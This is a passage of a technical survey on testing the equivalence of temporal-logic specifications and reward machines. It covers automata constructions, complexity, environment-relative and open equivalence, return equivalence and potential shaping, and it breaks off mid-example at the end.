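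*Engineering an LTLf Synthesis Tool* (Duret-Lutz, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses progression to build the whole DFA. Its translation stores each state's transitions in a decision diagram, as Pous does for automata in general. Each leaf holds the progressed formula and a bit for whether the trace may end there. One pass over the formula computes the progressions for all labels at once. *On-the-fly LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2026) builds on the same diagrams, whose paths represent all the possible progressions. This translation to DFAs has been part of Spot, a widely used software library for LTL and automata, since 2025. Spot can also compute the symmetric-difference (exclusive-or) product of two such automata.

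### Infinite traces and Büchi automata

An infinite trace has no last step at which an automaton could accept, so LTL needs a different acceptance condition. A Büchi automaton accepts an infinite trace if some run on it visits accepting states infinitely often. A trace can have more than one run because Büchi automata may be nondeterministic, with several possible next states for the same label. In a Büchi automaton for F G c, for example, a run can move from a waiting state to an accepting state at any step, but it can continue from there only on labels that contain c. The run is therefore accepting only if it moves when the coffee has become permanent. No deterministic Büchi automaton accepts the same traces.

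Swapping accepting and non-accepting states turns a DFA into one for the opposite property, but this fails for nondeterministic automata. It is much simpler to negate the formula before translating it. According to Spot's *Testing the equivalence of two formulas*, the library translates φ, ¬φ, ψ and ¬ψ into four automata and then runs two emptiness tests:

- φ ∧ ¬ψ: does any trace satisfy φ and violate ψ?
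- ¬φ ∧ ψ: does any trace violate φ and satisfy ψ?

The formulas are equivalent exactly when both answers are no. If only one is no, then one formula implies the other.

Take φ = G F c and ψ = F G c. The formula φ ∧ ¬ψ requires infinitely many steps with coffee and infinitely many without. The automata for φ and ¬ψ each need only two states, which record whether the latest label contained c, and they differ in which state is accepting. In the product, a loop that alternates between {c} and {} passes through an accepting state of each automaton, so the trace {c}, {}, {c}, {}, ... satisfies φ but not ψ. For ¬φ ∧ ψ, each automaton has to guess a point after which it restricts the labels. One then allows only labels without c and the other only labels with c, so no label satisfies both. This product accepts no trace, so ψ implies φ, but the alternating trace shows that φ does not imply ψ.

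In Spot's own, less obvious example, the tool reports that (a U b) U a and b U a are equivalent. This is because before a occurs for the first time, a U b can hold at a step only if b holds there.

A distinguishing trace for LTL is infinite, but a checker can always find one that consists of a finite prefix followed by a loop that repeats forever. If the product accepts some trace, the accepting run must visit some state s infinitely often, because the product has finitely many states. The run also visits accepting states of each automaton infinitely often, so between some two visits to s it passes through an accepting state of each. Repeating that stretch forever also gives an accepting run. The labels on the way to s form the prefix, and the labels from s back to s form the loop. For A and B under LTL, the prefix can be {c, o} and the loop {}.

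By the same argument, the emptiness test reduces to a search for a reachable loop that passes through accepting states of both automata. Graph algorithms find such a loop in time proportional to the size of the product automaton. Two LTL formulas are therefore equivalent if they agree on every trace that consists of a finite prefix followed by a loop repeated forever.

Many formulas can be compared with a simpler method. *Fast Obligation Translation and Synthesis* (Duret-Lutz, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2026) studies obligations, which are Boolean combinations of co-safe formulas and their negations. Every obligation has a deterministic automaton in which the states of each loop are either all accepting or all rejecting. After a quick preparation step, a program can minimise these automata as if they were DFAs, so it can test equivalence by comparing minimal forms. The three coffee formulas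 are obligations, and so is "get coffee and never step on a decoration", F c ∧ G ¬d. Fionda and colleagues' requirement that every request eventually leads to a delivery, G(req → F deliver), is not an obligation. Of 55 common specification patterns collected by Dwyer and colleagues, 40 are obligations.

### How hard the problem is

Checking equivalence is PSPACE-complete for both LTL and LTLf. An algorithm can do it using memory polynomial in the length of the formulas, although it may need exponential time, and no problem solvable in polynomial memory is essentially harder. This follows from De Giacomo and Vardi's account of satisfiability, the question of whether any trace makes a formula true. Two formulas are equivalent exactly when no trace satisfies one and violates the other, and a formula is unsatisfiable exactly when it is equivalent to false.

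De Giacomo and Vardi show that the LTLf problem is this hard by encoding planning problems as formulas. Each formula describes the initial situation, the effects of each action and the goal, and it is satisfiable exactly when a plan exists. A fast equivalence check for all formulas would therefore also quickly determine whether any such planning problem has a solution.

An automaton for an LTLf formula can be too large to store in polynomial space. *Hybrid Compositional Reasoning for Reactive Synthesis from Finite-Horizon Specifications* (2019) gives worst-case sizes that are exponential in the formula's length for a nondeterministic automaton and doubly exponential for a DFA. A PSPACE algorithm avoids storing either automaton by exploring the nondeterministic one a state at a time, keeping only the current state and computing successors as needed.

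A code-lock task shows where the second exponential comes from. Suppose the agent must finish by repeating some five-bit code that it entered earlier. A DFA has to track the set of codes entered so far, because any of them might be repeated at the end. There are 2⁵ = 32 codes, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible sets. With six bits there are 2⁶⁴ sets. The formula grows only polynomially with the number of bits. Spot includes generators for LTL formulas whose DFAs are doubly exponential in size, which developers can use as stress tests, and Spot (2026) added variants that are recognisable as obligations from their syntax alone.

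Ordinary task formulas rarely need this sort of memory. *LTLf Synthesis under Partial Observability* (2020) reports that constructing a DFA from an LTLf formula takes about as long as constructing a nondeterministic automaton from it, and that after minimisation the exponential gap between the two often does not appear in practice. This is one reason tools build DFAs despite the worse theoretical bound.

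### Running times

For formulas as short as the coffee examples, the check is practically instantaneous. Roy and Huang's learner identifies an unknown formula by comparing many candidates, and they timed whole learning runs on a laptop-class Apple M4 Pro processor. The formulas use three propositions, and their size is the number of operators and propositions, with a negated proposition counted as one. For formulas of size 5, such as A and C, the slowest run took 0.11 seconds including all its equivalence checks, so no single check took longer than that.

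Roy and Huang also replaced progression with automata built by LTLf2DFA and MONA:

| Size of target formula | Whole run with progression | Whole run with MONA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.83 s | 0.78 s |
| 3 | 0.79 s | 0.80 s |
| 5 | 0.87 s | 0.97 s |
| 6 | 1.81 s | 1.98 s |
| 7 | 8.82 s | 9.92 s |

About 0.7 seconds of each figure is the time to start a separate process. At size 7, most of the remaining time goes into generating millions of candidate formulas. Before running either method, the learner tries a fixed pool of short traces, which settles most comparisons. The table therefore shows that both methods are fast enough for this use, but not how much faster one is than the other on a single hard pair.

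Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, converted 15 million LTL formulas to a stylised English form and back, then used Spot's equivalence checker to compare each result with the original. All 15 million pairs were equivalent. The comparisons were easy because the conversion preserves a formula's structure, but the experiment shows that the checker can handle very large batches.

Harder test sets come from competitions in synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from formulas. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) uses Spot on 1,145 such instances with a 300-second limit, and Spot timed out while building a DFA on 30 of them (2.6%). Duret-Lutz and colleagues tested Spot's new translation of obligations on 494 formulas with a 60-second limit. The new translation was considerably faster than the old one, and minimising the automata added almost no time.

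Older comparisons of the tools are out of date because Spot gained direct translation of LTLf in 2025. In *Symbolic LTLf Synthesis* (2017), MONA solved about twice as many cases as Spot within 120 seconds, but Spot then had to handle LTLf through LTL. De Giacomo and Vardi describe such a translation, which adds a proposition that is true up to the end of the finite trace and false forever after. Spot's developers call the old route through LTL "very slow" in the notes for the 2025 version.

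In the 2017 tests, cases that exceeded the time limit ran out of memory when given more time. A practical checker therefore needs a third answer besides "equivalent" and "different". Roy and Huang limit their search to 100,000 pairs and report a failure beyond that. Such a failure does not establish equivalence, even though the search has found no difference by then.

### The same text under different semantics

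Two correct tools can give opposite answers about the same pair of formulas, because the answer depends on whether traces are finite or infinite, whether X means strong next (false at the last step) or weak next (true at the last step), and whether the empty trace counts. The table gives the correct answers for four pairs. Only the last column includes the empty trace.

| Formulas | Infinite traces | Finite, strong next | Finite, weak next | Finite, strong next, with empty trace |
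|---|---|---|---|---|
| G F c and F G c | different | equivalent | equivalent | different |
| F X c and X F c | equivalent | equivalent | different | equivalent |
| G X c and X G c | equivalent | different | equivalent | different |
| ¬X c and X ¬c | equivalent | different | different | different |

In the second pair, F X c under strong next means that coffee occurs at some step after the first. Under weak next, X c is true at the last step whether or not the agent ever gets coffee, so F X c is true on every non-empty trace. A reward based on it would go even to an agent that does nothing. In the third pair, strong next causes the problem because G X c requires every step to have a successor, which no finite trace can satisfy.

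These conventions differ between current tools. Roy and Huang write X for strong next, as De Giacomo and Vardi do. In the LTLf syntax of Duret-Lutz and colleagues, X is weak next and X! is strong next. If someone copies formula B, F(c ∧ X F o), into that syntax unchanged, the trace {c} satisfies it, because the office requirement, X F o, is automatically true at the last step. The agent can then complete the task by ending the episode as soon as it has coffee. Comparing A with the miscopied B still shows a difference, but the shortest distinguishing traces change.

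The empty trace matters less for rewards, since a run of at least one step never produces it, but it can still affect an equivalence verdict. Roy and Huang allow the empty trace, which satisfies G F c (no step violates it) but not F G c (no step fulfils it). In one of their experiments with deliberately misleading hints, the target was G F a and the learner returned F G a. They count this as a failed identification, although the two formulas agree on every trace with at least one step. A user can exclude the empty trace from such a check by adding the condition F true to both formulas.

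Checking an episodic task under LTL can also miss a delay in reward. Over infinite traces, F c is equivalent to F(c ∧ X true), because every step has a successor. Over finite traces, the second formula becomes true only one step after c first holds, so an agent rewarded at first success would receive its reward one step later. If the episode ended when c first held, the agent would receive no reward. For episodic tasks, the comparison should therefore use LTLf with the same next operator as the training code.

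### Related logics

LTLf cannot express every property that a finite automaton can check. For example, De Giacomo and Vardi show that it cannot require a trace to have even length. For similar reasons, it cannot describe the machine that rewards every tenth coffee. They propose linear dynamic logic on finite traces (LDLf), which puts regular expressions inside temporal operators. The formula ⟨ρ⟩φ holds if some stretch of the trace starting at the current step matches the regular expression ρ and φ holds where that stretch ends. LDLf can express exactly the properties that finite automata can, and checking equivalence is still PSPACE-complete. *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (Smith and Vardi, 2021) uses nondeterministic automata in place of the regular expressions.

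Metric temporal logic adds time limits, such as "coffee within five time units". If time advances in discrete steps, equivalence stays decidable, because "within five steps" is short for a disjunction of formulas with at most five next operators. If events can happen at arbitrary real-valued times, equivalence over infinite runs is undecidable for the full logic. A formula can then require events to repeat after exactly one time unit, and since any number of events can fit into that unit, it can encode the computation of a Turing machine. Equivalence is decidable again if the logic allows time intervals but no exact delays.

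Signal temporal logic replaces propositions with comparisons on real-valued signals, such as speed < 2. It is undecidable over continuous time for the same reason. With discrete steps, a fixed maximum duration and linear comparisons, checking equivalence reduces to a finite set of questions about linear inequalities, which existing solvers can decide.

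## Equivalence given what the environment allows

The checks so far treat two specifications as different if they disagree on any trace, including traces the environment cannot produce. Formulas A (coffee, then the office at the same step or later) and B (the office strictly after the coffee) disagree on the one-step trace {c, o}. In the office gridworld, coffee and the office are on different squares, so this difference never affects an agent.

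Environment-relative equivalence ignores infeasible traces. Roy and Huang define it for two formulas φ and ψ. Let L(M) be the set of feasible traces of an environment M, and let L(φ) △ L(ψ) be the symmetric difference of the two formulas. Then φ and ψ are equivalent relative to M if

L(M) ∩ (L(φ) △ L(ψ)) = ∅.

Two reward machines are equivalent relative to M if they give the same rewards on every feasible trace. This relation keeps every equivalence that holds on all traces and may add others.

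### What an agent's experience can settle

A program that learns a reward machine from an agent's runs cannot establish more than this relation, because those runs never include an infeasible trace. In a driving task from Xu and colleagues, a car has to reach a destination, stopping for exactly one time unit at intersections when it is on an ordinary road and not stopping when it is on a priority road. In a typical run, their learner inferred a machine that differed from the true one but gave the same rewards on every feasible trace. A search that is not restricted to feasible traces can reject such a machine, even though it is correct in every episode that the car can drive.

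Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, call the cause partial reachability, meaning that a given environment may never trigger some of a reward machine's transitions. Roy and Huang's results suggest this is common. With unrestricted traces, their learner returned the target formula itself in 85 of 100 runs. In four test environments, it did so in only 30 of 80 runs, and in the other 50 it returned a different formula that agreed with the target on every feasible trace.

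### Searching the environment and both specifications together

The pair search can decide environment-relative equivalence of two reward machines if it also tracks the environment's state. It explores triples (s, u, v) of an environment state and two machine states, starting with one triple for each possible initial state of the environment. From (s, u, v), it considers every action a and every state s′ with p(s′ | s, a) > 0, instead of every label. The label σ of the step (s, a, s′) determines which rewards it compares and the next triple, (s′, δ₁(u, σ), δ₂(v, σ)). The rest of the search is unchanged. If the rewards differ, the search can return a distinguishing trace and the actions that produce it, so a user can replay the run in a simulator.

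Roy and Huang do the same for LTLf formulas, replacing u and v with two progressed formulas and stopping at a triple where the formulas' end values differ. Both versions depend only on whether each probability is positive, so a difference that appears once in a billion episodes counts as much as one that appears in every episode.

The example environment is a corridor of three cells, with the start on the left, the coffee in the middle and the office on the right. The agent can move left or right, a move into a wall leaves it in place, and each step has the label of the cell where it ends. The table compares A with C (both errands in any order). Each entry gives the label, the rewards from A's and C's machines, and the next triple.

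| Triple (cell, A, C) | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| (start, u₀, u₀) | {}; 0, 0; same triple | {c}; 0, 0; (coffee, u₁, coffee done) |
| (coffee, u₁, coffee done) | {}; 0, 0; (start, u₁, coffee done) | {o}; 1, 1; (office, t, t) |
| (start, u₁, coffee done) | {}; 0, 0; same triple | {c}; 0, 0; (coffee, u₁, coffee done) |

Once both machines are in t, they give no more rewards, so the search is complete after six comparisons. A and C are equivalent in this corridor. The unrestricted search found a difference at the pair (u₀, office done), but that pair never arises here because the agent cannot reach the office without passing the coffee.

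Suppose a second door opens directly between the start and the office. The agent can go through it on its first step, reaching the triple (office, u₀, office done) with rewards 0 and 0. A step left then takes it to the coffee, where A's machine gives 0 and C's gives 1. The search returns the trace {o}, {c}, which is now feasible. This difference affects training because, at γ = 0.9, an agent trained on C gets the same return of 0.9 for fetching and delivering the coffee as for visiting the office first and leaving the coffee undelivered.

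A and B are equivalent in both versions of the corridor, and wherever else coffee and office are in different cells. Their machines differ only in how they respond to {c, o} in u₀, and no step has that label. They are also equivalent if c means that the agent has collected coffee, as Alechina and Logan define it. In that case, carrying coffee into the office produces the label {c, o}, but both machines have already left u₀. Removing impossible labels from the alphabet is therefore not always enough, since a label can be possible at some points in a run and impossible at others.

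The environment state in each triple also makes it easier to compare machines that output reward functions instead of numbers. The checker has to evaluate the two functions only on steps that can happen. If moves in the office gridworld are deterministic, there are 108 × 4 = 432 such steps, out of the 46,656 conceivable ones.

### How long a feasible distinguishing trace can be

Let |M| be the number of environment states, and let the machines have m and n states, so there are at most |M| · m · n triples. Suppose a run visits the same triple twice before the rewards first differ. Cutting the steps between the two visits leaves a shorter run that is still feasible, because it continues from the same environment state, and that ends with the same difference in rewards, because both machines continue from the same states. A shortest distinguishing run therefore never repeats a triple, so it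 has at most |M| · m · n steps.

Xu and colleagues proved a much larger bound,

2^|M| · (m + n + 2) − 1.

The exponential factor comes from turning the environment into a DFA before combining it with the machines. Different runs can produce the same labels, so this DFA has to track the set of states the environment might be in, and there can be 2^|M| such sets. The search over triples does not need the DFA because a single run is enough to show that a trace is feasible.

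The machines for A and B have three states each and the office gridworld has 108 squares, so the product bound is 108 × 3 × 3 = 972 steps. The exponential bound is 2¹¹¹ − 1, or about 2.6 × 10³³ steps. Xu and colleagues used training episodes of 1,000 steps in their office experiments, which is far too short by the exponential bound but long enough by the product bound for machines of this size.

*Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a later learner that uses automata suggested by a language model. It gives a minimum episode length close to the product bound, equal to the larger of two terms. One is |M|(|A| + 1)², where |A| is the number of states in the true reward machine. The other also depends on the size of the suggested automata. Neither term is exponential in |M|.

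Counting groups, as for minimisation, lowers the product bound to |M|(m + n − 1), or 540 steps in the example. Two machine states belong to the same group at an environment state s if no feasible continuation from s has yet distinguished them. With no lookahead, there is one group for each environment state. Each step of lookahead either splits at least one group or shows that no group will split again, and there can be at most |M|(m + n) groups.

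### Two cases from standard test environments

Roy and Huang's test environments include Taxi, a standard benchmark in which a taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. The proposition p holds while the passenger is in the taxi, and g holds once the taxi has delivered the passenger. The formulas F g and F(p ∧ F g) are not language-equivalent, since the trace {g} satisfies only the first. But they agree on every feasible trace, because the taxi cannot deliver a passenger it has not picked up. Dropping the pickup clause therefore does not change the task.

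The other case comes from their version of the office gridworld, where a trace begins with the label of the start square. The agent always starts on the same unmarked square. Any formula that requires it to start on a marked square, such as o ∧ F c, is therefore equivalent to false in this environment, and the agent would never receive a reward based on it. Checking whether a new specification is equivalent to false or true in the environment is a simple way to find tasks that are impossible or that every run completes.

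### Why random runs are no substitute

It is often easier to run the agent at random and compare the two specifications on the resulting traces than to search a model of the environment. Roy and Huang measured how well this works. When their learner stopped after comparing its hypothesis with only three alternatives, it sometimes returned a wrong formula, giving 135 wrong hypotheses in the four environments. They tested each one on rollouts of uniformly random actions, averaging ten steps each.

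| Environment | Wrong hypotheses | Exposed within 300 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| DoorKey (find a key, open a door, reach a goal; two layouts) | 15 | 15 |
| Office gridworld | 105 | 6 |
| Taxi | 15 | 0 |
| Total | 135 | 21 |

Within the first 60 rollouts, the tests exposed only 3 of the 135. Random testing worked much better on unrestricted traces, where 60 tests exposed all 44 wrong hypotheses. In an environment, two formulas disagree only after several specific actions occur in the right order, which rarely happens when actions are random. Some of the incorrect formulas that Roy and Huang used as misleading hints had counterexamples only on feasible traces of 14 to 26 labels, longer than a typical rollout.

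The undetected hypotheses disagreed with the target on at most an estimated 0.2% of rollouts. At 0.2%, 300 rollouts miss the difference with probability 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55%. Passing the tests still provides some statistical evidence because, by Roy and Huang's bound, 300 independent rollouts have at least a 95% chance of exposing a hypothesis that disagrees with the target on more than 1% of rollouts.

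But this bound applies only to random behaviour. A trained agent pursues reward, so in every episode it may produce a trace that random actions almost never produce. In the corridor with two doors, for example, an agent trained on C might learn to visit the office first every time.

A search that stops early also does not establish equivalence. Roy and Huang's learner searches at most 30 actions ahead, so they used a complete search to decide which final hypotheses were correct.

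### Assumptions written as formulas

For a physical robot, nobody may have a full list of environment states. An author can still express facts about the environment as a temporal-logic formula E. Two formulas φ and ψ are equivalent under E if

E → (φ ↔ ψ)

holds on every trace. A checker tests whether any trace satisfies E and exactly one of φ and ψ, which takes the usual automata plus one for E. If every feasible trace satisfies E, then formulas that are equivalent under E are also equivalent relative to the environment. A reported difference may be a false alarm, because E may allow traces that the environment does not.

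The assumption G ¬(c ∧ o), "never coffee and office at the same step", makes A and B equivalent. The assumption ¬o W c suits the original corridor. The operator W, weak until, is like U except that c may never occur, in which case o must never occur either. Under this assumption A and C are equivalent, because if both errands happen, the office cannot come before the first coffee.

Writing ¬o U c instead would be a mistake. That formula also makes A and C equivalent, but it assumes that the agent gets coffee, which is part of the task and not a fact about the corridor. Under this assumption, F c is equivalent to true, so a checker would accept a rewrite that drops the coffee requirement.

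If E is contradictory, all specifications are equivalent under it, since no trace satisfies E and so none can reveal a difference. This can happen by accident. Suppose a door alternates between open and shut, and the author writes

G(open → X ¬open) ∧ G(¬open → X open).

Infinite traces can satisfy this formula, but over finite traces with strong next, the last step always violates one half of it because there is no next step. The checker would then report that F c and G ¬c are equivalent on all non-empty traces. Testing whether any non-empty trace satisfies E catches this error but not the one with ¬o U c. Evaluating E on recorded episodes can catch both if the recordings include failures. An episode in which the agent never gets coffee violates ¬o U c, which shows that the assumption is false.

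Fairness assumptions concern the long run. For instance, G F open means that the door is open infinitely often. Under this assumption, F(c ∧ F open), "coffee, and an open door at that step or later", is equivalent to F c over infinite traces. Without it, the two formulas differ on traces where the door stays shut from the first coffee onwards.

Such assumptions are useful even with a complete model of the environment. If a shut door opens with probability 0.1 at each step, it stays shut forever with probability 0. But Shehab and colleagues count an infinite run as feasible if each step has positive probability, so the run on which the door never opens is feasible. A search would report the corresponding trace as a difference between the two formulas unless the author excludes it by assuming G F open.

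Assuming fairness does not make two reward machines equivalent if they give different rewards, because the rewards differ at some finite step and any finite run can normally still continue in a fair way. Over finite traces, G F open is not a fairness assumption, since it only requires the door to be open at the last step.

A specification can also include assumptions. *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues, 2026) uses GR(1), a common form in which a list of assumptions implies a list of guarantees. Each list can contain conditions on the first step, conditions on every step and conditions of the form G F p. Comparing E → φ with E → ψ is the same as comparing φ with ψ under E.

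However, E → φ has a loophole when used as a basis for rewards, because any trace that violates E satisfies the implication. If E is G F open and the agent can hold the door shut, it can earn the reward by doing so forever. Kouteili and colleagues follow a convention that helps prevent this. The G F conditions among the assumptions may mention only propositions that the environment controls, and those among the guarantees may mention only propositions that the system controls.

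In their results, a general LTL learner that did not make this distinction produced 51 formulas from example traces, and no controller could satisfy 12 of them. One of the 12 was F x, where x was a request signal that only the environment could send.

### Propositions the agent does not control

*Open Implication* (Greimel, Bloem and colleagues, 2008) uses the same distinction to define another kind of equivalence. It divides the propositions into inputs, which the environment sets, and outputs, which a controller sets. A controller satisfies a formula if the formula holds for every sequence of inputs. Two formulas are open equivalent if exactly the same controllers satisfy them.

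One of their examples is an arbiter, a circuit that receives requests r and sends acknowledgements a. It has two possible specifications:

- φ = (G F r) → G(a → X(¬a U r))
- φ′ = G(a → X(¬a W r))

Both formulas require the arbiter to wait for a new request after an acknowledgement before it sends another, but φ requires this only if requests keep coming forever. The trace {a}, {a}, {}, {}, … contains no requests, so it satisfies φ and violates φ′. The formulas are still open equivalent. When the arbiter sends the second acknowledgement, requests could still keep coming forever, and in that case it has already violated φ. A controller that must satisfy φ for all inputs therefore has to wait for a new request.

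Greimel and colleagues call a trace clairvoyant if, at some step, the controller chooses an output after which it can no longer guarantee φ for all future inputs. They prove that every controller for φ also satisfies ψ exactly when all traces that satisfy φ but not ψ are clairvoyant. To check this, their algorithm first computes the automaton states from which a controller can still guarantee φ. It then searches for a trace that stays within these states, satisfies φ and violates ψ.

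The problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, so the worst case takes doubly exponential time, whereas ordinary LTL equivalence needs only polynomial memory. In the thesis *Open Implication*, Greimel (2007) considers the check for full LTL mainly of theoretical interest.

This check is practical for GR(1) specifications. Greimel and colleagues applied it to two specifications of an arbiter for the AMBA AHB bus, a shared connection between the components of a chip. Their tool could build controllers for at most 7 competing components from the old specification and up to 15 from the new one. Earlier work had not proved that the two specifications matched. The check showed that every controller for the new specification also satisfies the old one. Running the check and then building a controller from the new specification took less time than building one from the old specification.

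Open equivalence is appropriate for a controller that must meet its specification whatever the environment does. It is too weak to justify replacing one reward with another in reinforcement learning, where the agent maximises an average over the inputs that occur. Suppose the requests in the arbiter example always eventually stop. Then G F r is false, and every policy satisfies φ, even one that sends an acknowledgement at every step. That policy violates φ′, so an agent would learn different behaviour from rewards based on the two formulas. Similarly, all formulas that no controller can guarantee are open equivalent to one another, although an agent may be able to satisfy some much more often than others.

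### When the model is wrong or changes

An environment-relative verdict depends on the accuracy of the environment model, but some errors in the model are harmless. If two specifications agree on every feasible trace, they still agree after an action becomes unavailable, because this change only removes traces. Changes that add traces, such as a new door, a new start square or a moved coffee machine, can invalidate the verdict. Even closing a door can add traces if a blocked move leaves the agent in place. In the original corridor, a shut door between the coffee and the office would make the trace {c}, {c} feasible. When it is unclear whether a transition is possible, the model should therefore include it, although the check will then occasionally report a difference that cannot occur in the real environment.

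If the model allows every trace, the check is the same as checking equivalence without a model, and a finding of equivalence holds however the environment changes. It makes sense to run this unrestricted check first and use a model only if it finds a difference. An infeasible distinguishing trace does not prove that the specifications are equivalent in the environment, because they may also differ on a feasible trace.

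A check meant to cover every episode has to include all the start states that training uses, and these are easy to overlook. Roy and Huang fix the start of each environment. In Taxi, a single random seed determines the destination and the positions of the taxi and the passenger. In their office gridworld, o ∧ F c is equivalent to false, but it would not be if the agent could start in the office.

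Errors in the labelling function can also produce traces that the model excludes. *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (2022) describes a coffee delivery in which the agent uses an estimated labelling function. The estimate adds a false proposition to the coffee step and detects the office one step too early, when the true reward is still 0. With these labels, the reward machine for the task no longer encodes the rewards the agent receives. Similarly, if an image classifier detects coffee and office together even once, it outputs the label {c, o}, and A and B may then give different rewards even though the two squares are far apart. The model should therefore include every label the classifier might output, including wrong ones.

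Running both reward machines in step during training is a further safeguard that adds almost no overhead. If their rewards ever differ, the environment model omits a feasible trace, and the labels recorded up to that point form a distinguishing trace.

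## Equal rewards, equal returns and equal optimal policies

Environment-relative equivalence relaxes output equivalence by limiting the traces on which two reward machines must agree. Another way to relax it is to require equal returns or equal optimal policies instead of equal rewards. Programmers often alter rewards on purpose, for example by adding a small reward for coffee so that the agent learns faster, and expect the trained agent to behave as before. Checking output equivalence can't test that expectation, because the altered machine gives different rewards from the original.

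Output equivalence implies return equivalence, because equal reward sequences have equal discounted sums. Return equivalence implies policy equivalence. A policy's expected return is an average over the infinite traces it can produce, so if two machines give the same return on every trace, each policy has the same expected return under both. In any environment, the two machines therefore have the same optimal policies.

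Equal rewards imply equal returns, and equal returns imply equal optimal policies, but neither converse holds. Suppose one machine gives a reward of 1 at every step from the moment the agent completes formula A, and another gives a single reward of 10 at completion. With γ = 0.9, both reward sequences have a discounted value of 10 at completion, so the returns are equal although the rewards differ. Doubling every reward in either machine doubles its returns but leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

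### A test for equal returns

Two reward machines give equal returns on every infinite trace exactly when each reachable pair (u, v) of their states has a number c(u, v), unrelated to the proposition c, that meets two conditions. It is 0 at the initial pair, and for every label σ

ρ₁(u, σ) − ρ₂(v, σ) = c(u, v) − γc(u′, v′),

where (u′, v′) is the next pair. The number c(u, v) is the first machine's future return from that pair minus the second machine's.

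The conditions are sufficient. If we multiply the equation for each step i of a trace by γⁱ and add up the first n steps, the right side reduces to c(u₀, v₀) − γⁿc(uₙ, vₙ). The first term is 0, and the second shrinks to 0 as n grows because c takes only finitely many values. The two returns are therefore equal.

The conditions are also necessary. Suppose the returns are always equal, and some prefix of k steps leads to the pair (u, v). The difference in total return is d, the fixed difference from the prefix, plus γᵏ times the difference in future returns. This sum is 0 for every continuation, so the difference in future returns is always −d/γᵏ. That value is c(u, v), and comparing it with the value one step later gives the equation.

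A checker can run this test by adding one number to each entry of the pair search. It stores 0 with the initial pair and computes the number for each next pair as

c(u′, v′) = (c(u, v) − ρ₁(u, σ) + ρ₂(v, σ)) / γ.

If the next pair is new, the checker stores the number for it. If the pair already has a different number, the machines are not return-equivalent. The search still needs at most m × n × k steps. It should use exact fractions, because repeated division by γ magnifies rounding errors.

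A conflict also yields a distinguishing trace, because two prefixes lead to the same pair with different numbers. If the same infinite continuation follows both prefixes, for example {} forever, the difference in future returns is the same in both cases and cannot match both numbers. The machines therefore give different returns on at least one of the two traces.

The test requires each trace to have a single run in each machine; for nondeterministic weighted automata, some such comparisons are undecidable. To restrict the test to feasible traces, the checker can store a number with each triple (s, u, v), starting from 0 at every initial triple.

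### Potential shaping

The test is closely related to potential shaping, a standard way of adding intermediate rewards. The programmer assigns a number Φ, called a potential, to each state and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to every reward. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that adding this term never changes the optimal policies. Toro Icarte and colleagues apply the idea to reward machines by assigning potentials to machine states.

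Take the machine for A with γ = 0.9, and give u₁ ("coffee done, office still to do") a potential of 0.5 and the other two states a potential of 0. The rewards become:

- 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 for getting the coffee;
- 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05 for each further step without the office;
- 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for the delivery.

Waiting in u₀ still earns 0, and completing both errands in one step still earns 1. On the trace {}, {c}, {}, {o}, the shaped machine outputs 0, 0.45, −0.05, 0.5. The return is 0.405 − 0.0405 + 0.3645 = 0.729, the same as before. If the agent gets coffee and never delivers it, the discounted penalties for waiting exactly cancel the 0.45 reward, and the return is 0.

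The test finds c = 0.5 at the pair (u₁, u₁) and 0 at the other two reachable pairs, so c is the potential. Shaping any machine with a potential that is 0 in the initial state gives a return-equivalent machine. A converse also holds if the potential may depend on the states of both machines. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) proved the corresponding result for ordinary reward functions in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Two reward functions give equal returns on every possible run from an initial state exactly when they differ by potential shaping that is 0 in initial states, apart from arbitrary changes on transitions the agent can never reach.

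Another way to compare two machines is to remove any shaping first. Let b(u) be the return from state u if every later label is {}. Shaping each machine with b as the potential puts it into a normal form. In the shaped machine for A, b(u₁) = −0.05/(1 − 0.9) = −0.5, and the new rewards are 0 for coffee, 0 for waiting and 1 for delivery, the same as in the original machine. Two machines are return-equivalent exactly when their normal forms are output-equivalent and b has the same value at their initial states. Software that only tests output equivalence can therefore decide return equivalence.

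### Discount factors and time limits

Unlike output equivalence, return equivalence holds for a particular γ. Suppose someone trains an agent at γ = 0.99 on the machine shaped for 0.9. If the office is d steps beyond the coffee, fetching and delivering the coffee is worth −4.5 + 5.5 × 0.99ᵈ when the agent gets it. This is negative for d ≥ 20, so the agent does better by leaving the coffee alone. Under the original machine, delivering is always better than doing nothing.

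Time limits can also break the guarantee. After n steps, shaping has added γⁿΦ(uₙ) − Φ(u₀) to the return. If training stops then and ignores later rewards, an agent holding undelivered coffee keeps a shaping reward of 0.5 × 0.9ⁿ. A learner can avoid this by adding an estimate of the return after the cut-off. Without this estimate, returns match on every finite trace only if all the individual rewards match, which is output equivalence.

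Such rewards can look misleading. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically by treating each label as an action the agent may choose freely, calculating the best return from each machine state, and negating it. For the task of delivering coffee without stepping on decorations, the potentials are −0.9 before the agent gets coffee, −1 afterwards, and 0 in terminal states. The agent then receives 0.09 for each idle step before it gets coffee, 0.1 for each idle step afterwards, and 0.9 or 1.0 for breaking a decoration.

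This machine raises every infinite return by 0.9, so it does not favour breaking decorations, although it appears to. Breaking a decoration at the first step and wandering forever both give 0.9, compared with 0 under the original machine. If episodes stop after ten steps and later rewards are not estimated, wandering gives only 0.586, so an agent that cannot finish the task in time does better by breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that bad terminal states cannot have a different potential, because the proof by Ng and colleagues requires all terminal states to have the same one.

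### An edit that changes the agent's route

A programmer might split the reward for A more simply, paying 0.5 for the coffee and 0.5 for the delivery, with no charge for waiting. This looks much like the shaped machine, but it can change the optimal policy. Suppose the environment offers two routes, and choosing one closes off the other. The first passes the coffee at step 1 and reaches the office at step 11. The second passes a different coffee machine at step 5 and reaches the office at step 6. Counting the first step at full value, the returns at γ = 0.9 are:

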